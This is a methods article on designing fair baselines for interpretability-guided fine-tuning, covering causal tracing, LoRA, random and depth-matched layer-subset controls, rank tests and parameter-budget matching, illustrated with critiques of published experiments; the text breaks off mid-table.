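# Baselines for judging interpretability-guided fine-tuning: random layer subsets and matched parameter budgets

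## What interpretability-guided fine-tuning claims and what a baseline must rule out

Interpretability-guided fine-tuning is a family of methods for adapting a trained neural network to a new task. Researchers first use an attribution method to measure how much each internal part of the network contributes to some behaviour. They then train only the highest-scoring parts, or train those parts more strongly than the rest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this approach "locate-then-update" in *Navigating by Old Maps* and list knowledge editing (changing single facts in a model) and unlearning (removing specific knowledge) among its uses.

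Papers on interpretability-guided fine-tuning usually report a higher score than ordinary training gives, and they credit the attribution for the gain. The higher score alone doesn't establish this, because a method that trains a quarter of a network differs from ordinary training in several ways, only one of which is the choice of quarter.

### Layers, fine-tuning and LoRA

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer contains two blocks. The attention block carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron; some papers write "feed-forward network") transforms the vector at each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in.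 Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this for token $i$ and layer $l$ as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h$ is the vector, known as the hidden state, $a$ is the attention output and $m$ is the MLP output. Since each block contributes a separate term, a researcher can overwrite one term and see how the prediction changes.

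The blocks compute with large matrices of numbers, called parameters or weights. Pre-training sets these numbers using a huge general corpus, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. At each step, an optimiser calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, and the learning rate sets how far it moves. If the rate is too small, the model hardly learns the task in the time available, and if it is too large, training becomes unstable or wipes out earlier abilities. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter in the network.

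Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA computes

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

where $x$ is the input to the matrix and $h$ here is its output. $W$ stays frozen. Training changes only $B$, which has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$, which has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$, so the trainable numbers drop from $dk$ to $r(d+k)$. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16, that means 131,072 instead of about 16.8 million. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ starts at zero, so the added term is zero at first and training begins from exactly the original model.

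The constant $\alpha$ scales the added term. Hu and colleagues note that, with the Adam optimiser, tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. Two LoRA runs with the same stated learning rate but different values of $\alpha/r$ therefore don't take comparable steps. LoRA can add its small matrices to any subset of the weight matrices, such as those in every layer (full-depth LoRA) or those in a few layers picked by an attribution method.

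### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed causal tracing, which other papers call activation patching, to find out where a GPT-style model recalls a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the correct next word is "Seattle". The procedure takes three runs of the same model:

1. *Clean run.* The researcher feeds in the prompt, stores every hidden state, and records the probability of "Seattle".
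2. *Corrupted run.* The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model now lacks much of the information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. *Restored run.* The input stays noisy, but at one layer and one token the researcher overwrites the hidden state with its stored clean copy. The later layers compute as usual from there, and the researcher records the probability again.

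The score for that state is its indirect effect,

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle}),$$

the amount of lost probability that one clean state brings back. Repeating the restored run at every layer, and averaging over many prompts, gives a map of the network. An attribution score is the number that a layer or component gets out of such a procedure. *X-Edit* (2026), a method for correcting medical image classifiers, has a simple version with one score per layer: restore the MLP activation of each layer in turn, measure how far the correct label recovers, and keep the $k$ layers with the largest effect. The same three runs also serve in *KUDA* (2026), an unlearning method for language models.

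Meng and colleagues averaged their results over 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

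These scores are less precise than they look. Restoring the MLP output of one layer is usually not enough to bring the answer back, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a window of 10, following Meng and colleagues, so a high MLP score for layer 15 measures the effect of restoring the ten layers around it. Tracing also usually tests components one by one, while fine-tuning changes the chosen ones together, so the eight layers with the best individual scores may not be the best set of eight. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a method that traces several components at once, and they report that it finds more influential subsets than existing approaches do.

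Some papers instead score layers by ablation, which means setting a component's output to zero or to an average value and measuring how much worse the model does. Ablation tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while restoration tests whether it is sufficient to recover the answer. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classes both as causal attribution and points out that the compute adds up, because each component normally needs its own forward pass.

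### From scores to a training run

A recent pipeline shows how the scores turn into a training method. Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, start from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 28 layers, and score every layer by ablation before any training. For each input $x$ they take the token $t^*$ that the model itself thinks most likely, and they zero the attention output and the MLP output of the layer in separate runs. The score of layer $l$ is

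$$I_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\Big[\,\big|p(t^*|x) - p_{a_l \leftarrow 0}(t^*|x)\big| + \big|p(t^*|x) - p_{m_l \leftarrow 0}(t^*|x)\big|\,\Big]$$

with $N = 250$ inputs in the main experiment. They rank the layers, put LoRA matrices into the top eight, freeze everything else, and train for three epochs (passes through the data). Some kind of ranking is unavoidable here, because 28 layers contain more than three million different subsets of eight and nobody can train them all.

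The formula measures how strongly a layer affects what the model already does. The token $t^*$ is the model's top-ranked token, whether or not it is correct, and because the formula takes an absolute value, the score doesn't show whether removing the block helped or hurt. Zuo and colleagues checked the choice of token on 500 labelled items and found similar accuracy after training when they used the correct answer instead. This suggests the choice of token is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether a layer that matters before training is also a good layer to train.

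Zhang and colleagues give a general form of the method, $\theta' = \theta + M \odot \Delta\theta$, where $\theta$ is the original parameters, $\Delta\theta$ is the update and $M$ is a mask that multiplies the update entry by entry. In the strict form, the mask contains only zeros and ones, so it freezes some parameters and trains the others. A mask with values between zero and one trains every parameter, but by different amounts. Scaling each layer's learning rate by its attribution score is a common way to get a similar effect. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses relevance scores for individual parameters to guide fine-tuning. One variant in *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) varies the LoRA rank instead of the learning rate. The rank ranges from 1 for low-scoring matrices to 32 for high-scoring ones, with an average of 8.

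Learning rates can be set layer by layer without attribution. *Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (2025) lowers them with depth, from $10^{-2}$ in the first layer to $10^{-4}$ in the last, on the view that memorisation tends to occur in early layers. If a model trained with attribution-scaled rates improves, the gain could therefore come from varying the rates across layers rather than from the attribution.

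### A running example

Take a model with 32 layers and 8 billion parameters. Causal tracing gives each layer a score, and the researchers train the eight highest-scoring layers and freeze the other 24. If all layers have the same shape and the embedding tables are small enough to ignore, this run trains about 2 billion parameters. Suppose it reaches 74 per cent accuracy on the target task, while full fine-tuning at its default learning rate reaches 70. (The accuracies are invented.)

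An arm is one method in such a comparison, with its own training runs and tuning. The targeted arm is the run on the eight traced layers.

### Three claims and the comparisons they need

The four-point gap in the example can appear in a paper as support for any of these statements:

- Training this way gives a higher score.
- Training this way gives the same score more cheaply.
- The attribution found the right place to train.

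Authors often combine claims about quality, efficiency and where adaptation happens in the model. Zuo and colleagues report that adapting their eight layers beat full-depth LoRA at rank 16, by 59.1 to 56.9 per cent on average over eight commonsense benchmarks, with 3.5 times fewer adapter parameters. They also write that the layer scores capture "genuinely causal structure in the adaptation process". The comparison with full-depth LoRA tests some of these claims much more directly than others.

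A claim of a higher score should be tested against the method people would otherwise use, provided that method gets a fair chance. The example shows only that the targeted arm beats full fine-tuning run at its default settings. That is useful to a practitioner who was going to use those defaults, but it doesn't explain why the gap exists or show whether it would persist with a better learning rate for full fine-tuning.

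Testing the efficiency claim requires a comparison with other methods that train few parameters. Full fine-tuning trains every parameter, so any restricted method looks efficient beside it, even one that uses no attribution. On the GLUE language benchmark, Hu and colleagues reported an average of 87.2 for LoRA on RoBERTa-base with 0.3 million trainable parameters, against 86.4 for full fine-tuning with 125 million. They took the full fine-tuning figure from earlier work, so the 0.8-point difference warrants some caution. Still, LoRA performed comparably with about 400 times fewer trainable parameters and no attribution. To support the efficiency claim, a targeted method therefore has to beat LoRA at the same parameter budget (the number of parameters that training may change).

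"Cheaper" can also refer to storage, memory or time. Training fewer parameters means smaller files and less memory for the optimiser, but not necessarily faster training. As Zuo and colleagues explain, the whole network still runs forward on each uncached step, and the backward pass can stop early only if all the layers below some depth are frozen. If tracing picks layer 1 among its eight, the backward pass must run through all 32. Scoring also takes time, which Zuo and colleagues put at 20 to 62 seconds with 30 inputs. In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, by contrast, localisation time rises steeply with model size.

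The control for the claim about location is a random subset of eight layers, trained in the same way as the traced eight. If the random subsets average 74 per cent, the attribution contributed nothing, even though training the traced layers did beat full fine-tuning. If they average 71, three of the four points gained over full fine-tuning depend on the choice of layers. Traced layers might also beat random ones every time while both lose to a well-tuned full fine-tuning run. In that case the attribution works, but the method still isn't worth using.

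Zuo and colleagues compared their layers with random ones in a separate experiment on a 36-layer model. On a Chinese instruction dataset, their choice gave up to 25 per cent lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text). This is evidence for the location claim on that model and dataset, but it doesn't show how much of the 2.2-point gain on the commonsense benchmarks came from the choice of layers.

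"The right place" can mean where the model computes the behaviour now, which tracing measures, or where training improves the behaviour most, which matters for fine-tuning. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes, citing Hase and colleagues, that the locations activation patching identifies are not necessarily the best ones to edit. Chen and colleagues offer one possible reason in *Navigating by Old Maps*. The components that matter for a task shift during fine-tuning, so researchers who choose components by analysing the model before training can end up freezing ones that the trained model would have used. If fine-tuning the traced layers works no better than fine-tuning random ones, that therefore doesn't prove the tracing was wrong about the original model.

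### Rival explanations of a gain

Four explanations other than good attribution could produce the gap between 74 and 70.

Any subset of layers might work as well as the selected one, because neighbouring layers may be close to interchangeable. Meng and colleagues conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of the middle MLP layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) traced the "Seattle" fact in Pythia-12B and found two groups of layers. Many layers in each group could recover the answer alone, with no clear trend among them. This result covers one fact in one model, since the smaller models in the experiment gave no usable signal. But if layers are often this alike, the eight top-scoring layers could rank above the next eight mostly because of noise.

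*The budgets differ.* The targeted arm in the example trains 2 billion parameters and full fine-tuning trains 8 billion. A smaller budget may help when there is little data, because it leaves less room for overfitting, but may hurt when there is more. Zuo and colleagues found that full-depth LoRA improved steadily with rank, from 48.5 per cent on the commonsense tasks at rank 4 to 60.4 per cent at rank 32, so a smaller budget by itself was no advantage in that setting. Whether a smaller budget helps or hurts, a comparison with unequal budgets can't separate its effect from the effect of the layer choice.

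*The learning rate suits one arm.* Training all 32 layers can change the model's output much more per step than training eight layers at the same rate. Full fine-tuning may therefore need a lower rate than the targeted arm. A shared rate can decide the result by being too high for full fine-tuning or by leaving the targeted arm undertrained. Sharing a rate is common practice, and *Beyond Static Interpretability* uses a single rate of $10^{-5}$ as its standard setting. Tuning the new method carefully but running the baseline only once can also bias the comparison.

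*The restriction regularises.* Freezing any 24 layers limits how far the model can drift from its starting point, which can reduce overfitting and improve retention (how much of the model's earlier ability survives). In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues found that training the located components of Mistral-7B beat full fine-tuning on an arithmetic task but had no substantial advantage over training an equal number of random components. They suggest that training fewer parameters made the optimisation easier. Zuo and colleagues say their gains are consistent with implicit regularisation, though they also credit the causal signal.

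These explanations overlap. Regularisation, for instance, is one reason why any subset might do. A random layer subset is such a useful control because it has the same budget and the same number of frozen layers as the targeted arm, so a gap between the two can't come from either. It can't show whether concentrating the budget in eight layers was a good idea to begin with, and for that the comparison needs an arm that spreads the same budget over all 32. In the running example, the missing runs would be these:

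| Rival explanation | Run to add | Result that would favour the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any subset would do | Several random sets of eight layers, with the same training | The random sets also reach about 74 per cent |
| The budgets differ | LoRA in the traced eight layers and full-depth LoRA, with equal numbers of trainable parameters | The gap closes |
| The learning rate suits one arm | A search over learning rates for every arm | Full fine-tuning reaches 74 per cent at another rate |
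| The restriction regularises | Training of all 32 layers with a penalty for moving away from the original weights | The penalty alone gives most of the four points |

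## Drawing control layers and testing against them

A random layer subset shows how well the targeted arm would have done if its layers had been chosen without attribution, provided the two arms differ only in the choice of layers.

### Drawing the subsets

For each control in the running example, the researcher draws eight of the 32 layers at random without replacement and trains them the same way as the eight targeted layers. If the targeted run uses rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices, each control does too. The data, number of steps and rule for picking a checkpoint also stay the same, and if the researcher searched over learning rates for the targeted layers, the random subsets need a search as well. The researcher should draw all the subsets before training any of them and keep every one, because redrawing those that train badly inflates the random baseline.

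Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, ran a control of this kind. Their method adds LoRA only to layers whose output vector points in a noticeably different direction from their input vector, and the control adds LoRA to the same number of layers at random. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics problems and used commonsense questions to measure retention:

| Arm | Mathematics (%) | Commonsense (%) |
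|---|---|---|
| LoRA in all layers | 51.8 | 25.8 |
| LoRA in random layers | 51.4 | 27.1 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 52.2 | 31.8 |

Fine-tuning the selected layers improved retention by six points over full-depth LoRA, while fine-tuning random layers improved it by only 1.3, so most of the improvement depended on which layers the method chose. On mathematics, the selected layers beat the random ones by only 0.8 points. A control can support one claim in a paper and leave another nearly unsupported, so it needs a score on every outcome the paper reports.

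There are 10,518,300 ways to choose eight layers out of 32. Each of the eight targeted layers has a one-in-four chance of appearing in a random draw, so a draw contains two of them on average. About 7 per cent of draws contain none, and about 8 per cent contain four or more.

This overlap shrinks the gap between the arms. Suppose, as a simplification, that each trained layer adds a fixed amount to the score. Swapping the targeted set for an average random one then replaces only six of the eight layers, so the gap is three quarters of what it would be against eight layers from the other 24. In general, with $k$ trained layers out of $L$,

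$$\text{gap to random subsets} = \left(1 - \frac{k}{L}\right) \times \text{gap to subsets with no targeted layers}.$$

If the targeted arm scores 74 and random subsets average 71, the gap to non-overlapping subsets would be about four points. For a method that trains half the network, the gap to random subsets is only half the gap to non-overlapping ones.

It is better to keep the targeted layers in the draw and record how many of them each random subset contains. Excluding them would test a slightly different question, whether the chosen layers beat the rejected ones. It would also break the significance test described below, which treats the targeted set as one more draw from the same pool. If the targeted layers are better, random subsets that contain more of them should score higher. In the example, the score should rise by about half a point for each shared layer, which the researcher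 can check without any extra training.

### Matching depth and spacing

Uniform draws spread over the whole network, but layers with high attribution scores often cluster. If the eight traced layers all lie between layers 9 and 20, they differ from a uniform draw in depth as well as in attribution score. The targeted arm might then win because middle layers are good to train, and anyone could have chosen those without tracing.

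Some scoring methods mainly reflect a layer's depth. *ScopeSAE* (2026), a method for finding interpretable features across layers, compared several ways to select the most relevant layer for each token. Zeroing the whole hidden state always selected the earliest candidate layer, because removing an early state destroys everything computed after it. Removing only what each layer adds spread the selections across all the candidates. Zuo and colleagues' score, which zeroes the output of one block at a time, is closer to this second, safer approach. However, *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), a comparison of methods for selecting neurons, found that attribution methods mostly chose neurons in early-to-middle layers, while selection by weight size favoured late layers. It includes a layer-matched control for this reason.

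To draw a depth-matched subset, the researcher divides the network into bands, counts the targeted layers in each band, and draws the same number from each. *ReCast* (2026) similarly splits a network into contiguous groups, but it then takes the best-scoring layer from each group to spread its probes across depth. If the traced set has five layers in 9–16 and three in 17–24, bands of eight layers give 56 × 56 = 3,136 matched subsets.

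Matching reduces statistical power because the matched subsets share more layers with the targeted set, 4.25 on average instead of the two expected without matching. At half a point per replaced layer, the expected gap falls from 3 points to 1.9, even if the attribution is as good within each band as across the network. Narrower bands match depth more closely but increase the overlap further. If the method chose all eight layers of one band, the only matched subset would be the targeted set itself, and the researcher would need wider bands.

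If the targeted layers are contiguous, the control layers should be too. A 32-layer network has 25 blocks of eight consecutive layers, few enough to train each one in a separate run. But adjacent blocks share seven of their eight layers, so the 25 blocks provide much less information than 25 independent draws would.

If the targeted arm beats uniform draws and ties with depth-matched ones, the attribution identified a good region of the network but not which layers within it to tune. A practitioner could still use that result, which would also suggest trying to fine-tune the region directly, without the tracing.

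Layer spacing can matter as much as depth, as a pruning method for vision-language models shows. *INTERLACE* (Madinei, Solgi et al., 2025) removes a quarter of a model's layers and fine-tunes an equal number to repair the damage. It looks for groups of three neighbouring layers that barely change the hidden state. In each group, it drops the more redundant of the first two layers, fine-tunes the other, and freezes the third. On Qwen3-VL-8B, it drops nine of the 36 language layers and tunes another nine. Training lasts one epoch on about 240,000 examples.

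Their random arm drops nine randomly chosen layers and tunes a random nine of the remaining 27. They also test two designs relevant to layer spacing. One assigns roles by position, always dropping the first layer of each selected triplet and tuning the second. The other drops one consecutive block and tunes the block after it.

| Arm | Average over 12 benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model, nothing dropped | 84.3 |
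| INTERLACE | 72.7 |
| Selected triplets, roles fixed by position | 69.1 |
| Random layers dropped and tuned | 62.1 |
| Consecutive blocks dropped and tuned | 47.9 |

Averaged over the four benchmark groups, the random arm kept 85.1 per cent of INTERLACE's score and the consecutive arm kept 65.1 per cent. Madinei and colleagues take this as evidence for their similarity-based selection, but the random arm both drops and tunes different layers, so the 10.6-point gap could come entirely from a worse choice of layers to drop. To test the choice of tuned layers, a researcher would drop the same nine layers as INTERLACE in both arms, then tune INTERLACE's chosen layers in one arm and a random nine of the remaining layers in the other.

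The random arm also loses INTERLACE's spacing between dropped layers. INTERLACE never drops two neighbouring layers, because every triplet ends with a frozen layer. A uniform draw of nine layers out of 36 includes at least one neighbouring pair about 93 per cent of the time, and the consecutive arm suggests that long runs of dropped layers are very damaging. The arm with fixed roles keeps the selected triplets and most of the spacing, and it trails INTERLACE by only 3.6 points. Much of the 10.6-point gap therefore seems to come from the choice of triplets and the spacing of dropped layers, and less from the score that decides between two neighbours. Choosing triplets at random, with roles assigned as before, would separate the effect of selection from that of spacing.

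Madinei and colleagues report one result per benchmark for the random arm and do not say how many layer subsets they drew or how many seeds they used. A gap of more than ten points is unlikely to be training noise, but if it comes from a single draw, nobody can tell whether that draw was typical.

### The rank test

With several random subsets, a simple test shows how surprising the targeted arm's score is. Let $m$ be the number of random subsets and $b$ the number that score at least as well as the targeted set. Then

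$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+m}.$$

If the attribution carries no information about which layers are good to train, the targeted set is equivalent to another random draw and is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks. The value $p$ is then the probability of ranking at least as high as it did. The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the targeted set itself, so $p$ can never be zero. The test doesn't require scores to be normally distributed.

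The number of random subsets limits how small the p-value can be. With five subsets, it can't go below 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the targeted arm beats all of them. With 19 the minimum is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. If 19 subsets average 71 in the running example but two of them reach the targeted arm's score of 74, then $p = 3/20 = 0.15$. The paper should report both this p-value and the average gap of three points, since the p-value doesn't measure the size of the gain.

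Testing several models can make up for drawing few random layer subsets on each. Pang and colleagues report that their selected layers beat random ones on all four models they tested. Even with one draw per model, four wins out of four would happen by luck only one time in 16. But this calculation assumes the models are independent, and they may not be. If a score ranks early layers highest in every model, and early layers happen to train well in all four, the wins are closer to one result than to four independent ones.

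The meaning of a small $p$ also depends on how the controls are drawn. With uniform draws, it means that the targeted set is unusually good among all sets of eight layers, while with depth-matched draws it means only that the set is unusually good for its depth.

If a network is small enough, researchers can train every subset. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, did this with ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. The paper's method computes the size of the gradient in each of seven layer groups on images the model gets wrong, then retrains the three groups with the largest gradients. An earlier version of the paper claimed that this identifies the layers to repair. Seven groups form 35 triples, and Pasichnyk retrained all of them from one checkpoint that made 453 errors on the test set.

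The gradient-selected triple removed a net seven errors and ranked eleventh of 35, so $p = 11/35 = 0.31$. The best triple removed 18 errors and the worst added 20. Pasichnyk concluded that the selection was no better than chance and withdrew the claim. The selected triple also had an advantage, because the gradients came from the same test images used for scoring.

These 35 runs also show that a single control can easily mislead. The selected triple finished ahead of 24 of the other 34, so it would have had about a 71 per cent chance of beating one randomly chosen triple, and it would have beaten both of two such triples about half the time. Pasichnyk writes that the earlier version went wrong by comparing against a handful of random picks.

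This evidence is limited, partly because the best and worst runs differ by only about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The seven groups also differ greatly in size (one contains only the scale and shift values of a normalisation step), so the comparison mixes location with parameter budget. A $p$ of 0.31 can't prove that the gradients were useless. Fine-tuning the 15 triples that contain the top-ranked group removed 6.2 errors on average, while fine-tuning the other 20 added 1.4. That pattern was found in the same 35 runs, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

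### Variation between subsets and between runs

Two random subsets can differ in score because some layers are better to train than others. Two runs on the same subset also differ, because the training seed changes the order of the data and the starting values of the LoRA matrices. Repeating a run on the same subset with new seeds measures only the variation due to the seed.

As an invented example, suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between subsets and 0.8 points between seeds. A researcher compares the targeted set with one random subset, using a single run of each. If the attribution is no better than random selection at choosing layers, the difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the targeted set would lead by three points or more about one time in ten.

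Running five seeds per arm lowers the standard deviation only to 2.2, because the researcher is still comparing just two sets of layers. An error bar calculated from the seeds alone would be about 0.5 points, which would make a three-point lead look like overwhelming evidence. That error bar would be correct for the claim that these eight layers beat those other eight, but far too small for the claim that choosing layers by attribution beats choosing them at random.

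The average over $m$ random subsets with $r$ seeds each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{subset}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{mr}.$$

With a fixed number of runs $mr$, the second term doesn't change, so using more subsets with fewer seeds each lowers the standard error. In the example, 20 runs give a standard error of 0.38 points with twenty subsets and one seed each, but 0.77 with four subsets and five seeds each.

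The targeted arm has only one set of layers, so only extra seeds can make its estimate more precise. In the rank test, though, both arms must be scored the same way, so if the targeted score is a mean of five runs, each random subset's score must be too. Alternatively, the researcher can enter one targeted run, chosen in advance, in the test and use the extra runs only to estimate the size of the gap. Comparing the best of five targeted runs with single control runs would give the targeted arm a lead from noise alone.

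Pasichnyk's repeated runs show that two repeats may not be enough to judge this noise. The gradient-selected triple removed seven errors in one run and eight in another, but a different triple removed 22 in an earlier experiment and only nine when Pasichnyk reran it under the standardised protocol. That difference of 13 errors is about a third of the range across all 35 triples, so the exact order of the middle ranks probably means little.

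Attribution also adds variation, because a different sample of prompts can produce a different top eight. Pang and colleagues tested this for their similarity score on Llama-3.2-3B and found that the ranking from 100 examples correlated at 0.999 with the ranking from 1,000, while the ranking from a single example correlated at 0.938. Causal tracing may not be this stable. A researcher can check by scoring the layers on each half of the prompts and counting how many of the top eight change.

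### Controls chosen by a rule

Comparing the targeted arm with random subsets tests whether the attribution beats chance. A targeted arm that passes this test might still do no better than a simple rule, and some of these rules take almost no effort to apply. Each of the following sets contains eight layers in the running example and gets the same training as the targeted arm.

| Control | What a tie with the targeted arm would suggest |
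|---|---|
| Eight lowest-ranked layers | The ranking doesn't predict which layers train well |
| First eight or last eight layers | Position in the network is enough |
| Eight middle layers | A common default does the same job |
| Eight layers with the largest gradients | The causal intervention adds nothing to a cheaper score |
| Eight layers ranked for a different task | The ranking isn't specific to the task |

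The last eight layers are an especially useful comparison because training them requires the shortest backward pass of any eight layers. If they match the eight traced layers, they achieve the same result with less compute. A fixed set like this avoids the variation that comes from random drawing, but it can't replace the random subsets because it doesn't give a distribution of chance results.

For the gradient control, Pang and colleagues give a suitable score. They measure how sensitive the correct answer is to small changes in a layer's parameters:

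$$I_l = \operatorname{mean}_{i,\,j}\; g_{ij}^2$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the correct answer to example $i$ with respect to parameter $j$, and the mean runs over all examples and all parameters in layer $l$. Taking a mean instead of a sum stops large layers from ranking high merely because of their size. Computing the score takes one backward pass per example and no intervention on the network.

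Different scores can also rank layers similarly. Across four models and two tasks, Pang and colleagues found rank correlations between −0.76 and −0.91 for this gradient score and the similarity of a layer's input and output, so layers that change their input more also tend to have larger gradients. If the gradient control shares seven of its eight layers with the targeted set, a tie is almost guaranteed and provides little evidence about the eighth layer. Researchers should therefore report how many layers each rule-based control shares with the targeted set.

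Overlap matters most for the wrong-task control, in which the researcher runs the same attribution on, say, translation prompts and then trains the selected layers on arithmetic. If these layers do as well as the ones traced for arithmetic, the method may have found layers that are easy to adapt for almost anything. The gain could be real, but it wouldn't support the claim that the method found where the model does arithmetic. Pang and colleagues' gradient scores suggest that this could happen, since for both mathematics and code they were high in the early layers, fell with depth, and rose again at the end. Pasichnyk's gradient method selected the same three groups in networks trained with two different optimisers, which Pasichnyk took as a sign that the method measures a property of the architecture.

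Training each layer alone is a more direct check. Pang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.2-1B and found that the layers differed in how much training them improved mathematics and how much it damaged other abilities. In the running example, 32 such runs would show whether layers with higher attribution scores tend to produce larger gains when trained. As with tracing, though, the best single layers may not make the best set. In Pasichnyk's experiment, the group ranked sixth of seven by gradient appeared in all three of the best triples.

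### Training the lowest-ranked layers

Outperforming a control that trains the lowest-ranked layers doesn't show that the top-ranked layers beat chance, even though the contrast is usually large. A ranking can correctly identify harmful layers and still fail to identify good ones. In Pasichnyk's experiment, triples made mostly of low-ranked groups added 13 to 20 errors, yet the top three groups did no better than a typical lucky random draw.

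Fuad and Qian (2026), in *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery*, used this control to test their interpretability work. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-11B Vision to estimate floodwater depth from street images. The model passes visual information to its language layers through eight cross-attention layers (3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38). They scored each of these layers by averaging five measures, including how much its weights had changed in an earlier fine-tuning run and how well a simple linear model could predict flood depth from its activations. They then trained LoRA adapters on three selected sets of layers and on an "anti-configuration" of layers 3 and 13, which they expected to fail to learn the task if the ranking was meaningful.

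All four runs used rank 16, three epochs and 8,640 training images, with 960 images for evaluation.

| Trained layers | Trainable parameters | Mean error (cm) | Within 5 cm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 18, 23, 28, 33, 38 | 12.4 million | 3.53 | 81.0 |
| 8, 18, 23, 33, 38 | 10.3 million | 3.97 | 77.4 |
| 18, 23, 38 | 6.2 million | 4.41 | 75.2 |
| 3, 13 (anti-configuration) | 4.1 million | 6.07 | 65.6 |

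Fuad and Qian conclude that the anti-configuration's worse result validates their framework, but it also had only two layers, while the other arms had three to six. The error falls with each increase in the number of layers, a pattern that a larger parameter budget alone could produce. The biggest drop is from two layers to three, so the location of the layers may well have affected the error, but the runs aren't enough to tell by how much.

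The choice of layers doesn't follow the ranking either. Layers 3 and 8 have the lowest combined scores, at 0.180 and 0.331, while layer 13 has 0.457. Fuad and Qian put layer 13 in the anti-configuration because other tests suggested it harmed performance, but they put layer 8 in two of the selected sets. The smallest selected set includes layer 38, which ranks fifth, but not layer 28, which ranks third. The four runs therefore test the researchers' combined judgement about the layers more than the score.

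Depth is another possible explanation. Both layers of the anti-configuration lie in the first half of the network, while every selected set includes several layers from the second half. Simply training the late cross-attention layers might have worked as well. Fuad and Qian did not compare against a random subset, and they report one result per configuration without stating the number of seeds.

A better version of this test would be easy to design, because eight layers contain only 56 triples. Training all 56 would show exactly where the top three layers (18, 23 and 28) and the bottom three (3, 8 and 13) rank, with the same number of layers in every run. Even 19 random triples would be enough for the rank test to reach p = 0.05.

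### Choosing layers on the test data

The same study shows the risk of searching over subsets and reporting the best one. Before the training runs, Fuad and Qian tested which cross-attention layers the model should use at inference. They tried all 255 non-empty subsets of the eight layers under 383 combinations of conditions such as water depth, weather and prompt. For each combination, they kept the subset with the smallest error. The mean error fell from 12.46 cm with all eight layers to 4.76 cm with the best subsets, and they concluded that some layers suppress useful information.

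They describe no separate images for checking the winning subsets, so part of the improvement must come from the search itself. If 255 subsets were equally good and their measured errors varied independently by chance, the smallest error would lie about 2.8 standard deviations below the average. Overlapping subsets have correlated errors, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Picking the subset on half of the images and measuring its error on the other half would remove the bias. The search also affected the later experiment, because one of the five measures in the ranking was how often a layer appeared in the winning subsets.

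The number of layers, $k$, creates the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a researcher tries training the top 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 layers, and all five choices are equally good. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.8 points, the best of the five will score on average about 0.9 points above their true level. A random arm that uses only the winning $k$ gets one attempt, while the targeted arm had five. The researcher should choose $k$ on validation data and report one final test score. If the comparison has to include the search over $k$, each control should use a random ordering of the layers, train the first 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16 in separate runs, and choose its best $k$ in the same way.

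## Matching the number of trainable parameters

If all layers have the same shape, a random subset of eight layers has the same number of trainable parameters as the targeted eight. At equal rank, LoRA in all 32 layers of a model trains four times as many parameters as LoRA in eight, so comparing them at equal budgets requires changing the rank of at least one, which has its own side effects.

### Counting

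On a weight matrix with $d_{in}$ inputs and $d_{out}$ outputs, LoRA's two thin matrices together have

$$r\,(d_{in} + d_{out})$$

trainable parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives most of the dimensions needed for an 8-billion-parameter Llama: 32 layers, hidden vectors of 4,096 numbers, an MLP width of 14,336, 32 attention heads and eight key-value heads. A copy of the Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, confirms these and adds that each head is 128 numbers wide. The key and value matrices therefore have only 8 × 128 = 1,024 outputs, because four attention heads share each key-value head. Someone who assumed 4,096 would overstate the LoRA count by 7.5 per cent.

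| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | LoRA parameters | Original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192r | 16.8 million |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 | 5,120r | 4.2 million |
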